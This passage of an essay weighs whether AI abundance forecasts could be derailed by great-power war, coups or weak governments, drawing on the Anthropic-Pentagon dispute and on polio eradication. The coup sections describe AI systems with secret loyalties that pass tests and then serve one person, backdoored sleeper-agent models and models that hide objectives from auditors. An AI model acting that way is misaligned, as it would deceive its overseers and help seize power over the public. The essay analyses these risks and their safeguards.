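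Tegmark proposes that both countries develop "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for particular purposes, such as finding drugs. Developers of more general AI would first have to give regulators numerical safety guarantees, as makers of jet engines do. He thinks each country would adopt such rules to protect itself, and that both would end up much richer than either could by taking over the planet.

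His plan largely avoids the commitment problem if both governments agree with him about the danger, because each would stay out of a race that would destroy the winner, even without a promise from the other. But if only one government agrees with him, it has a stronger reason to attack, because it expects to lose everything when the other finishes. In the example with *V* = 10, the value of keeping the peace falls from 2.6 to 1, while fighting today is still worth 4.4.

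According to Current Affairs, the word "entente" might make anyone with a sense of history shudder. In 1914 it referred to the partnership between Britain, France and Russia, and German leaders feared Russia's growing strength.

### How likely a preventive attack is

A preventive attack is one that a country makes to stop a future shift in power. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, have studied whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, could lead to one. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low. They thought war was more likely if a country was trying to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than if it was trying to prevent another country from gaining one.

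The country in the lead may be the more likely attacker. A country that alone has AGI expects to lose its advantage when a rival catches up, so it is the declining side even though it is the strongest. The entente strategy could put the democracies in this position, because Amodei would accept a lead that was only temporary. American strategists have already begun to discuss preventive strikes on Chinese data centers.

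An attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first, according to a later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, quoted in the newsletter Import AI. Amodei's essays argue for most of these beliefs. Leaders who find him persuasive may be more inclined to attack, whether or not he is right.

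Nuclear weapons are the main reason to expect peace. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI will not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike, or build a perfect defense against them. He thinks the task is too complex, nobody can rehearse it under real conditions, and the rival can use decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its bombs.

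Amodei is less confident because he thinks AI might locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that detect a launch. He admits that these things may not be feasible but considers the stakes too high to assume they aren't.

Fearon's argument is stronger, because a disarming attack has to work almost perfectly the first time. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and an attacker can destroy each one with 99% reliability. On average, three warheads survive, and if the failures are independent, the attacker has only about a 5% chance of destroying them all. A war between nuclear powers is therefore more like the case in the table where fighting destroys 80% of the wealth and the declining country keeps the peace.

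Leaders' beliefs about AI could matter more than its actual capabilities. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a country might attack because it wrongly thinks its rival will soon be able to disarm it. Sarah Kreps sees the greatest danger in a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, and suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that racing leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security.

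Kreps is right about openness, at least for wars that begin because one side misjudges the other's strength. The commitment problem remains even if both sides know everything, and more knowledge can make it worse. Powell notes that in 1939 the British government grew more certain of Hitler's aims, which made it less willing to accommodate him. Speed also makes large shifts in power more likely, so Brundage has the stronger case on that point.

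### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that fears falling behind can try to sabotage its rival's AI project rather than accept decline or start a war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* compares its own argument with that of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who propose a system of deterrence based on this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that the threat should deter any state from seeking sole control of the most powerful AI, because its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first with covert cyberattacks and in extreme cases by striking data centers.

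Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the AI powers are already in this situation, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They also argue that countries should keep AI that could be used as a weapon away from terrorists and rogue states, and use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

The two-period example shows why sabotage may be tempting even between nuclear powers. If *V* is 10 and open war would destroy 80% of the wealth, accepting decline is worth 1.4 and fighting is worth 1.1. Suppose sabotage would cost a tenth of tomorrow's wealth but keep the declining country's chance of winning at one half. Without retaliation, the country could expect 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 9 = 1.9. It would choose sabotage unless it thought the risk of escalation to open war was above about 60%. Nuclear weapons might therefore deter an invasion but not an attack on a data center.

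Cyberattacks also reward whoever acts first. Fearon compares this kind of problem to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can safely trust a truce. A government that has found a flaw in its rival's data centers faces a similar problem, because the rival may soon repair the flaw or attack first.

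*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. The United States and China could not hit hundreds of AI targets in each other's territory without nuclear weapons. They would also know too little about each other's progress to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the attack, so the threat may encourage countries to hurry.

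These objections are convincing about deterrence, but sabotage is still dangerous. An attack could fail to stop an AI project and still start a war. A country that couldn't tell whether a power failure was an accident or sabotage might also retaliate for an attack that never happened.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens, rather than try to win or slow the AGI race. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

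This is the most promising proposal, because a country can begin without trusting its rival. In the example, better defenses keep *q* from falling, which weakens the reason to attack today. But they are expensive, and Powell observes that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival forever costs more than trying to eliminate the threat. A permanent AI arms race could therefore become a reason for war.

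### Whether AI makes war less deadly

Andreessen would expect a war fought with AI to kill fewer people, because commanders with AI advisers should make fewer mistakes. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, is an early test of that expectation, although Iran is not a great power. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes how Maven, an AI targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

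One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. The cause is in dispute. Press reports that cite American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

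Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, as The Next Web reported, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The school strike does not prove Andreessen wrong, because nobody knows how many people a slower campaign would have killed, and a better AI might have noticed that the building was a school. But he considers only how good each decision is, and AI also increases the number of decisions. If AI cut the share of strikes that hit the wrong building from 2% to 1% but raised the number of strikes from 200 to 1,000 a day, the number of wrong buildings hit would rise from 4 to 10 a day.

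A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many officers work at once, so each may have had longer, but the pace leaves little time to check whether an old report is still true. Human approval protects civilians only if the person approving has time to check and is free to refuse.

If Andreessen is right that each war would kill fewer people, governments may start more wars because they expect few of their own people to die. In the example with *V* = 10, the declining country keeps the peace as long as war would destroy more than about 71% of the wealth. A technology that reduced the destruction below that level would make war the better choice for that country.

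### What a war would do to the promised cures

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would run in the same kind of building. Data centers are hard to hide because they are large, cannot move and need a great deal of electricity, and an attacker can disable one by cutting its power. Armed forces use commercial computing, which gives an enemy a reason to attack data centers that also serve hospitals and banks.

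Chips are even more exposed, because Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced ones and China claims the island. Production capacity elsewhere is growing slowly. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. This took more than four years even in peacetime, with a willing government and an experienced company.

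During a war over Taiwan, data centers outside the fighting would keep running on the chips they already had. If a fifth of those chips failed each year without replacement, about half would still work after three years. Laboratories could keep using existing models, but they could not expand as quickly as Amodei's forecast requires, and the armed forces would want the remaining chips too.

To show the military importance of AI, Amodei imagines how a country with 100 million AI geniuses might divide them. He assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence, and another 10 million to general scientific advancement. This is only an illustration and he leaves half of them unassigned, but he assigns four times as many to defense as to science, even though the country isn't yet at war.

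Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of the world's annual output. In the first year, China's economy would be about 17% smaller than without a war, and the American economy about 7% smaller. A blockade without a war would cost the world about half as much. The economy has come to depend more on AI chips since that estimate, so the loss might now be larger. A nuclear exchange would be far worse.

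Past wars suggest that much of the damage would last. In *The Price of War* (2024), Federle and colleagues studied wars between states over the past 150 years. In countries where the fighting took place, output fell by about 30% and inflation rose by about 15 percentage points. Neighboring countries lost about 10% of their output within five years even if they did not take part, while distant countries lost little.

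A war over Taiwan would damage the supply of chips needed for AI, which enthusiasts for abundance expect to drive rapid growth. At 20% growth a year, an economy that had lost 30% of its output would recover in two years, but that growth would be harder to achieve with fewer chips. Distance would also protect other countries less than in earlier wars, few of which threatened a product that the whole world bought from one small island.

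A war could also delay a malaria vaccine that researchers had already designed. If the great powers divided into blocs, regulators in one bloc might reject trial results from another.

Donors would also have less to give. In February 2025 the British government announced that it would cut foreign aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defense. Britain was not at war, and a country fighting for its survival would probably cut much more.

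War can also speed up the development of medicines that armies need. During the Second World War the American and British governments helped companies mass-produce penicillin, partly to treat wounded soldiers, and civilians benefited for decades. A war in the 2030s might hasten treatments for wounds and infections, including malaria if soldiers had to fight where it is common. Research on Alzheimer's disease would be easier for a wartime government to postpone.

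## Coups and other seizures of power

A general who wants to seize his own capital, unlike one fighting a foreign enemy, has to ask his soldiers to break the law, and any of them can refuse. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent about 280 soldiers to the National Assembly. One of his commanders later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done so. The lawmakers voted to end martial law less than three hours after Yoon declared it.

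Every extra person a plot needs is another person who might refuse. Suppose it needs 20 commanders, each with a 90% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is about 12%. If the plot needs three commanders, the chance is about 73%.

Officers watch each other before deciding whether to support a coup. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argues that most officers want to be on the winning side and to avoid a civil war. Plotters therefore try to capture the broadcasting station early and make their victory look certain. According to the Financial Times' *Coups becoming rarer but exact a high price*, about 20% of coup attempts succeeded at the start of the millennium, but the rate later rose above 60%.

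### The people a ruler has to keep

A ruler also needs supporters to stay in power after a coup. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues call these essential supporters the "winning coalition". It may be a few hundred officers and officials in a military dictatorship, while in a democracy it is roughly as many voters as it takes to win an election.

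The size of the coalition affects how the ruler spends money. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion and can either split it evenly among the coalition's members or build a clean-water system worth $200 to every citizen. In a coalition of 1,000, each member would get $1 million, so they would rather have the money. In a coalition of 10 million, each would get only $100, so they would prefer the water. In this example, the ruler builds the water system only if the coalition has more than 5 million members.

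Coalition members have this power because the ruler needs their work. Soldiers guard the palace, clerks collect taxes and engineers maintain the electricity supply. If AI did all of this, the ruler would need only the few people who control the AI, and could stop paying or persuading anyone else. Amodei similarly argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumane those people will be.

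The political scientists Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone dispute the evidence for the theory. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008), they reran the statistics and found that much of the apparent effect of coalition size disappears after a proper correction for how democratic a country is. But the danger from AI depends on a weaker claim that is hard to doubt, that every ruler so far has needed the help of many people.

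### AI that obeys one leader

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe three ways to seize power without that help. They think that a very small group, or even one person, could do it, and that established democracies are also at risk.

In the most open of the three scenarios, a leader replaces soldiers, police and officials with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally. A president or prime minister is best placed to do this, because they already direct the armed forces and can present each replacement as a way to save money. A senior officer who commands a drone force could try it on a smaller scale.

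A leader seizing power would need AI that can do the work, machines that can use force, and control over whose orders the machines put first. Someone has to decide what an armed drone should do when its commander gives an illegal order. A president could insist that it obey, arguing that an army needs discipline.

The leader would not have to automate the whole army. Yoon sent about 280 soldiers to the National Assembly, and the same number of obedient machines might have removed the lawmakers, though holding the country afterwards would take many more.

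Legislators could refuse to pay for such machines, courts could forbid them, and developers could decline to build them. Officers could object while the army still needs them, but they would have to talk to each other first. Amodei expects powerful AI to be able to read the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government. A president with such a list could dismiss dissenting officers one at a time.

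### Hidden loyalties

The head of an AI company could gain influence over an army that buys the company's products. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that someone inside a company could give an AI system a secret loyalty. The system would pass tests and work normally for customers, then act for the person it was secretly loyal to. A foreign spy inside the company might try the same thing.

The plotter would need enough control over training to add the loyalty unnoticed, and would need customers to trust the system with something important, such as weapons. Many people work on each leading model today, so several of them would have to cooperate or fail to notice. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know what goes into a model. An AI with a hidden loyalty might also pass it on to the systems it helps to build.

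There is some evidence that hidden behavior can last. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to behave well until they received a particular signal and then do something harmful. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behavior. A coup would require much more of an AI than responding to a signal, because the AI would have to judge when to act and avoid detection for months or years.

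### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself. The group might be a company's leaders, officials running a national AI project, or officers who control a military data center. They would need a system well ahead of everyone else's, enough chips to run many copies, and nobody checking what they asked it to do.

One million copies of Amodei's powerful AI, working at ten times human speed, would do more than 800,000 years of human work in a month. Amodei imagines a "virtual Bismarck" that advises its owner on strategy. Such an AI could also look for weaknesses in the government's computers, design weapons, or work out which officials would change sides and what they would want in return.

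Competitors with nearly equal AI are probably the best protection, because the government could use their systems to defend itself. Inside a company, several people could review how its leaders use its computers. Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to build or stockpile military hardware.

A plotter could combine these methods. A company head with exclusive access could use that access to build a hidden loyalty into the army's next generation of drones. A president could offer a company protection from competitors in return for private use of its best model.

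### What would survive a takeover

A war destroys factories and ports, but a quick coup might leave them untouched. The new ruler would want the economy to keep growing and would presumably also want a cure for cancer. Much of the research and material output promised in the abundance visions could therefore continue.

If someone seized power, Altman's promise of wide distribution would fail immediately. Giving everyone superintelligence would strengthen the new ruler's opponents, so the public would probably get a weaker version, or one that reported on its users.

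Amodei hoped that AI could renew democracy, for example by making courts more impartial and helping people get the public services they are entitled to. A usurper might let impartial AI judges settle contract disputes, because that helps the economy, but not let them decide whether the government is legal.

A usurper might or might not share medical cures with the public. Once researchers have developed a drug, treating one more patient may cost little, so even a selfish ruler might give it to everybody. But a ruler could also reserve it for loyal citizens, who would have a strong reason to stay loyal. Patients in poor countries would be worse off still, because a malaria vaccine needs foreign donors and a usurper has no voters who care whether children abroad get it.

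Longer lives would make a dictatorship harder to end. Three weeks after Stalin died in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed about a million prisoners. Amodei thinks people might live to about 150, and dictators would presumably get life-extending treatment first.

### Growth after past coups

It is hard to measure how coups affect economic growth because officers often strike when the economy is already failing, so a bad decade after a coup may have other causes. Meyersson (2016), in *Political Man on Horseback*, addressed this by comparing successful coups with failed ones. Both kinds occurred in countries unstable enough for somebody to try, and luck had a lot to do with which attempts succeeded. He got similar results when he matched comparable countries and when he followed countries over time. His data included 457 coup attempts in 94 countries since the Second World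 War, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Professor Erik Meyersson's research on military coups featured in Bloomberg*.

Income per head typically grew 1 to 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly in the decade after a coup overthrew a democracy, the Financial Times reported. That would leave income about 9–12% lower at the end of the decade than it would otherwise have been. Meyersson found no clear effect when a coup replaced one autocrat with another, and growth sometimes improved.

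In *Uncertain Times*, Kevin Grier, Robin Grier and Henry Moncrieff estimated that successful coups lowered income per head by 10–12% within five years. A summary by PoliSciData attributes most of the loss to lower investment, weaker rule of law and more repression.

These losses are serious but small compared with the growth that Amodei hopes for. At 20% a year, an economy becomes 6.2 times as large in ten years. If a coup cut that rate by 1.3 percentage points, the economy would still become about 5.6 times as large. Nobody knows whether coups would affect growth in the same way when AI does most of the work. A usurper with robots might depend less on private investors, whose withdrawal caused part of the damage in past coups.

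The effect on public services may matter more. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Do military coups affect economic development?*, governments cut social spending after coups against elected leaders, which suggests that economic and political elites gained at the expense of everyone else. Bueno de Mesquita's theory would predict this, because a leader who depends on a smaller coalition has less reason to fund public clinics. Under a usurper, a country could keep most of the growth Amodei envisions but lose much of the improvement in health.

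Dictatorships can deliver material benefits, but the people who live under them cannot choose whether they get a dictator who does. An optimist could cite South Korea, where Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in 1961 and the economy then grew by more than 8% a year on average until his death in 1979. Another example is Chile, where infant mortality fell by about two thirds in the decade after Augusto Pinochet's coup of 1973. But Mobutu Sese Seko, who also took power in a coup, left what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo poorer than he found it.

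Park also needed healthy, educated workers for his export factories. If robots run the factories, a ruler gains less from keeping people healthy and would have to do it out of kindness, vanity or fear of unrest. Citizens might gradually lose influence this way even without a coup.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to stop the US government from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, two uses that could help someone seize power. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on those two uses, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

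Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for the two bans. He argued that surveillance law is out of date because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He also argued that today's AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that nobody has built proper oversight for them. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical for national defense, and the reliability objection will weaken as AI improves.

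Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it.

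The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She struck down the Pentagon's designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably, and accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained" AI models might shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

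Anthropic's refusal resembles that of the South Korean commander. A leader who wants to replace people with AI still needs companies to supply it, and they can refuse. Anthropic refused even though it says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It now argues that the appeals court's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If companies learn that refusing will ruin them, fewer will refuse a president who wants something worse.

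But this was a weak check on the government. The two bans existed only in a contract. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic could not see directly how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the bans. A president prepared to break the constitution would be unlikely to keep to a contract, and other companies were willing to sell without the restrictions.

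The Pentagon's supporters have a serious democratic argument that Anthropic should not decide how the United States defends itself, because no voter chose it to. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a conservative research group, argues that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of AI on which the military depends. A different company head could use the same control to keep AI from an elected government that was trying to put down a coup. Amodei acknowledges that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he lists AI companies among those who might seize power.

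A company that declines to sell a product is less dangerous than one that secretly controls a product it has sold. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no hidden access to the models it had supplied, and the government could buy from another company. The argument against Anthropic would be much stronger if it were the only possible supplier, because its refusal would then be a veto.

Congress would be better placed to settle both questions, since voters can replace its members. Amodei wants legislation to protect civil liberties from AI, and perhaps a constitutional amendment. If Congress banned the use of AI for mass surveillance, "all lawful uses" would no longer include it, and Anthropic would not need its own rule.

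Courts may also give a government more freedom during a war. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage military technology "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This caution is understandable, but a leader seeking more power could exploit it by starting or prolonging a war.

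### Slow armies and close competitors

Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting AI to spread slowly apply to much of government. Armies spend years testing equipment, and courts may keep human judges for decades. A president therefore probably could not soon use robots to replace the soldiers who guard a parliament, even though AI systems such as Claude analyze intelligence.

Slow adoption of AI by armies and courts offers less protection against a seizure of power in some cases. A group with exclusive access to powerful AI would not have to wait for any army or court to adopt it. A human judge can rule against a usurper but needs police to enforce the ruling. And an army that expects to fight an enemy with AI-controlled drones will be in a hurry to get its own.

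Competition between developers also helps. If several companies stay within a few months of each other, none has a large enough lead to overpower a government that can use the others' systems. But a small lead might grow, as Amodei fears. A government might also end the competition by merging the leading companies' work into one secret project to protect it from spies. And a president planning a coup could still buy from the company least likely to question how its systems will be used.

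### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to adopt rules for military AI before they depend on it. The rules would require the systems to follow the law instead of one person and to refuse to help with a coup. They would also prevent any small group from controlling a large part of the force. Amodei also worries about having too few "fingers on the button", and suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee AI weapons.

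Requiring several people to approve an order restores some of the protection that soldiers provide now. Suppose five officials must all agree before armed drones can operate inside the country, and each has a 30% chance of approving an illegal order. If they decide independently, the chance that all five approve is about 0.2%. But if the president appointed all five for their loyalty, the chance could be close to 100%, so the law should have legislators or judges choose some of them.

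A drone that wrongly refuses an order in battle could get people killed, which was part of the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the strictest rules only to operations at home. They would still have to allow for real emergencies, and usurpers usually claim to be facing one, as Yoon did when he said he was protecting South Korea from "anti-state forces".

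Sharing access to the best AI would make it harder for one group to outwit everyone else. Legislators, courts and outside auditors could then use the same models as the president and the AI company's leaders. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want data centers and the main parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries.

Wider access also helps spies and terrorists. A developer can limit this by keeping the model on its own computers, letting others use it remotely, and filtering out dangerous requests. But a developer planning a coup could then cut everyone off on the day it began. Putting copies under the control of two or three independent institutions would avoid this, although each extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

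Auditors could look for hidden loyalties in an AI system before an army or ministry used it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. The three teams that found it could study the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only ask the model questions.

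This is encouraging, but it means auditors need access to things companies keep secret. Researchers had also planted the hidden objective for an exercise, whereas a company head with a real plot could use the company's best AI to hide it, and might give the auditors one version of the model and the army another. Governments could reduce the damage from a loyalty that auditors missed by buying from several independent suppliers, so that no single company's systems made up the whole force. The suppliers would have to train their models independently too, because a loyalty could spread if one company trained its models on another's.

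Amodei also hopes for an international taboo against the worst uses of AI surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons, which he thinks should perhaps count as crimes against humanity. A dictator whom nobody could remove would not fear a trial, but the threat of one might still deter the engineers and officers whose help the dictator needed at the start.

For now, all of these plots still need people to change the training, sign the purchase order or switch off the logs, and those people can refuse or tell someone. Laws that protect engineers and officers who report a plot would cost little and could take effect quickly, but they will protect the public less as AI takes over more of the engineers' work.

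## Governments too weak or unaccountable to deliver the benefits

A country can miss most of the promised abundance even without a war or a coup. Its government may be too weak to deliver cures and growth, as many governments in poor countries already are, though AI could make weak governments more capable. Or its government may be able to deliver them but have little reason to, because it gets its money from AI companies and no longer depends on its citizens' work.

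### Ten years of growth at half the rate

Half of the 20% annual growth in Amodei's dream scenario depends on better economic decisions, and half on new technology. An income of $2,000 per person that grows at a rate *g* for *n* years becomes

2,000 × (1 + *g*)ⁿ

If an AI gives a finance ministry excellent advice, but the tax office collects little and ministers hand contracts to their relatives, the country gets only the growth that comes from technology. Losing the rest does about as much damage as a conflict that stops all growth after five years.

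| Growth over ten years | Income per person, fixed population | Income per person, population growing 2.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | $12,400 | $9,700 |
| 10% a year | $5,200 | $4,100 |
| 20% a year for five years, then none | $5,000 | $3,900 |
| 10% a year for five years, then none | $3,200 | $2,500 |

Because growth compounds, halving the rate removes nearly 70% of the gain. The last column matters because Amodei's 20% is growth in the whole economy, and sub-Saharan Africa's population grows by roughly 2.5% a year. After adjusting for population growth, even the dream scenario falls well short of China's present income of about $13,000 per person.

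The five-year cases are optimistic because in them conflict stops growth but does not reduce output. A typical war on a country's own soil cuts output by 30%, which would turn the $5,000 into $3,500.

Amodei's division of the 20% also counts some growth twice. His precedent for good decisions is East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century, and he adds another 10 points for technology. But those economies were also importing foreign machinery and know-how, so their 10% already included the spread of technology. He could reply, perhaps correctly, that AI will produce new technology much faster than East Asia could import it.

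East Asian governments could also carry out their plans. South Korea gave exporters cheap loans and could cut off companies that missed their targets. A government whose officials take bribes from the companies it lends to can adopt the same policy on an AI's advice and get nothing from it.

Amodei hopes that much new technology will reach poor countries through markets alone, as cell phones did in sub-Saharan Africa. Phones are an unusually favorable example, because a company can serve a whole town from one mast and its customers pay in advance. Electricity is far older, yet about 600 million people in the region still lack it, because a grid needs land rights, long power lines and customers who pay their bills. Solar panels are more like phones, so some new technology would probably spread even under a weak government.

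### How much better government has been worth

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues, suggests that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20% over roughly 25 years, mainly through more investment, schooling and health care. The study followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democracies during an economic slump, so an ordinary recovery can look like a benefit of democracy. To correct for this, Acemoglu and his colleagues compared countries that had similar growth in the preceding years. They got a similar estimate using regional waves of democratization, which push a country toward democracy for reasons that have little to do with its own economy.

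The economists Ruiz Pozuelo, Slipowitz and Vuletin dispute this in *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth* (2016), a reply to an earlier version of the paper. They asked 165 experts why particular countries had become democracies. In countries where the reasons had little to do with the economy, growth did not improve afterwards. But the experts already knew how events had turned out, which may have affected their answers.

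Who is right hardly matters for Amodei's forecast, because a gain of 20% over 25 years is only about 0.7% a year, and he hopes for 10% a year from better decisions. The benefit of an AI adviser could also be much larger than that of democracy, since an adviser might improve what the government does, while democracy changes who chooses it.

Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson found a much larger effect in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001). Europeans set up worse institutions in colonies where many settlers died of disease, so they used settlers' death rates to separate the effect of institutions from other causes of wealth. They estimated that institutions as good as Chile's could eventually make Nigeria up to seven times richer. David Albouy later objected that the death rates for 36 of the 64 countries were taken from other countries.

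A sevenfold increase is slightly more than Amodei's dream scenario would bring in ten years. If the estimate is right, good institutions might bring as large an increase as he hopes for, but the institutions in the study took centuries to develop.

### Polio and smallpox

Amodei is perhaps most optimistic about health campaigns. He points out that they have eliminated smallpox and nearly eliminated polio, and he expects AI to run them better by improving logistics and predicting how a disease will spread.

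Polio has since become a less encouraging example. The campaign began in 1988 and aimed to eradicate the disease by 2000. Afghanistan and Pakistan are the only two countries where the wild virus has never stopped spreading. The two countries together had five cases in 2021 and 12 in 2023, but 99 in 2024 (Wassilak, Mohamed and Bigouette, 2025, *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024*).

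Polio seemed to be retreating in early 2026, but cases rose later in the year. Afghanistan and Pakistan had reported six cases by May (Global Polio Eradication Initiative, *Pakistan and Afghanistan unite to protect millions of children*, 2026). By October 23, Afghanistan alone had 42, twice its total for all of 2025 (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Afghan officials blamed the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. Pakistan had its 11th case by December 1 (Herriman, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*, 2026). Fewer than 1% of infections cause paralysis, so these cases imply thousands of infections.

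The polio vaccine is cheap and is given as two drops in the mouth, but getting it to every child several times is difficult. *Overcoming barriers to polio eradication in challenging subnational geographies* (Khan, Khawas and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 campaigns planned between 2022 and 2024 in the south of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a Pakistani province on the Afghan border. Officials cancelled or shortened many of the campaigns because of attacks on vaccinators, and in one district a boycott stopped every campaign for 16 months. The worst cancellations left out 714,000 children, or 65% of those under five in the region.

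Even when campaigns went ahead, officials could not rely on the records. Vaccinators mark a child's finger to show that the child has had the drops, but some agreed with families to mark children who had not. According to official figures, campaigns missed only about 2% of children, but in follow-up surveys only four of the 19 campaigns met the national standard. An AI that planned the next campaign from the official figures would send teams to the wrong villages. It might detect that the figures were implausible, but somebody would still have to visit the families.

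Wassilak and colleagues think the main obstacle to polio vaccination in southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, Pakistan, is that people are tired of a government that keeps bringing polio drops and few other services. Some parents boycott the campaigns partly as a way of bargaining, since the government badly wants their children vaccinated and refusing gives them some influence. Some also distrust the vaccinators. The CIA ran a fake hepatitis B vaccination campaign in the country during its search for Osama bin Laden, and rumors then spread that polio workers were foreign agents too.

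In Afghanistan the authorities themselves have been the obstacle. They let vaccinators go from house to house in nearly every district in June and July 2024, then in August banned house-to-house vaccination across the country, which better planning software cannot overrule. Vaccinators working from mosques reach fewer children, because parents have to bring them. In June 2026 an independent panel concluded that the current approach in southern Afghanistan was not good enough to end polio there, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Technical Advisory Group sets priorities and benchmarks to end polio* (2026).

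Nigeria had more success under similar conditions. In 2016 polio reappeared in Borno State, where the militant group Boko Haram held so much territory that vaccinators could not reach about 469,000 young children. Health workers used satellite images to find inhabited compounds and GPS phones to track the vaccination teams, while soldiers retook villages or vaccinated children themselves. The World Health Organization certified Africa free of wild polio in 2020. AI could improve the maps and tracking, which supports Amodei's view, but the campaign also depended on the army's willingness to help.

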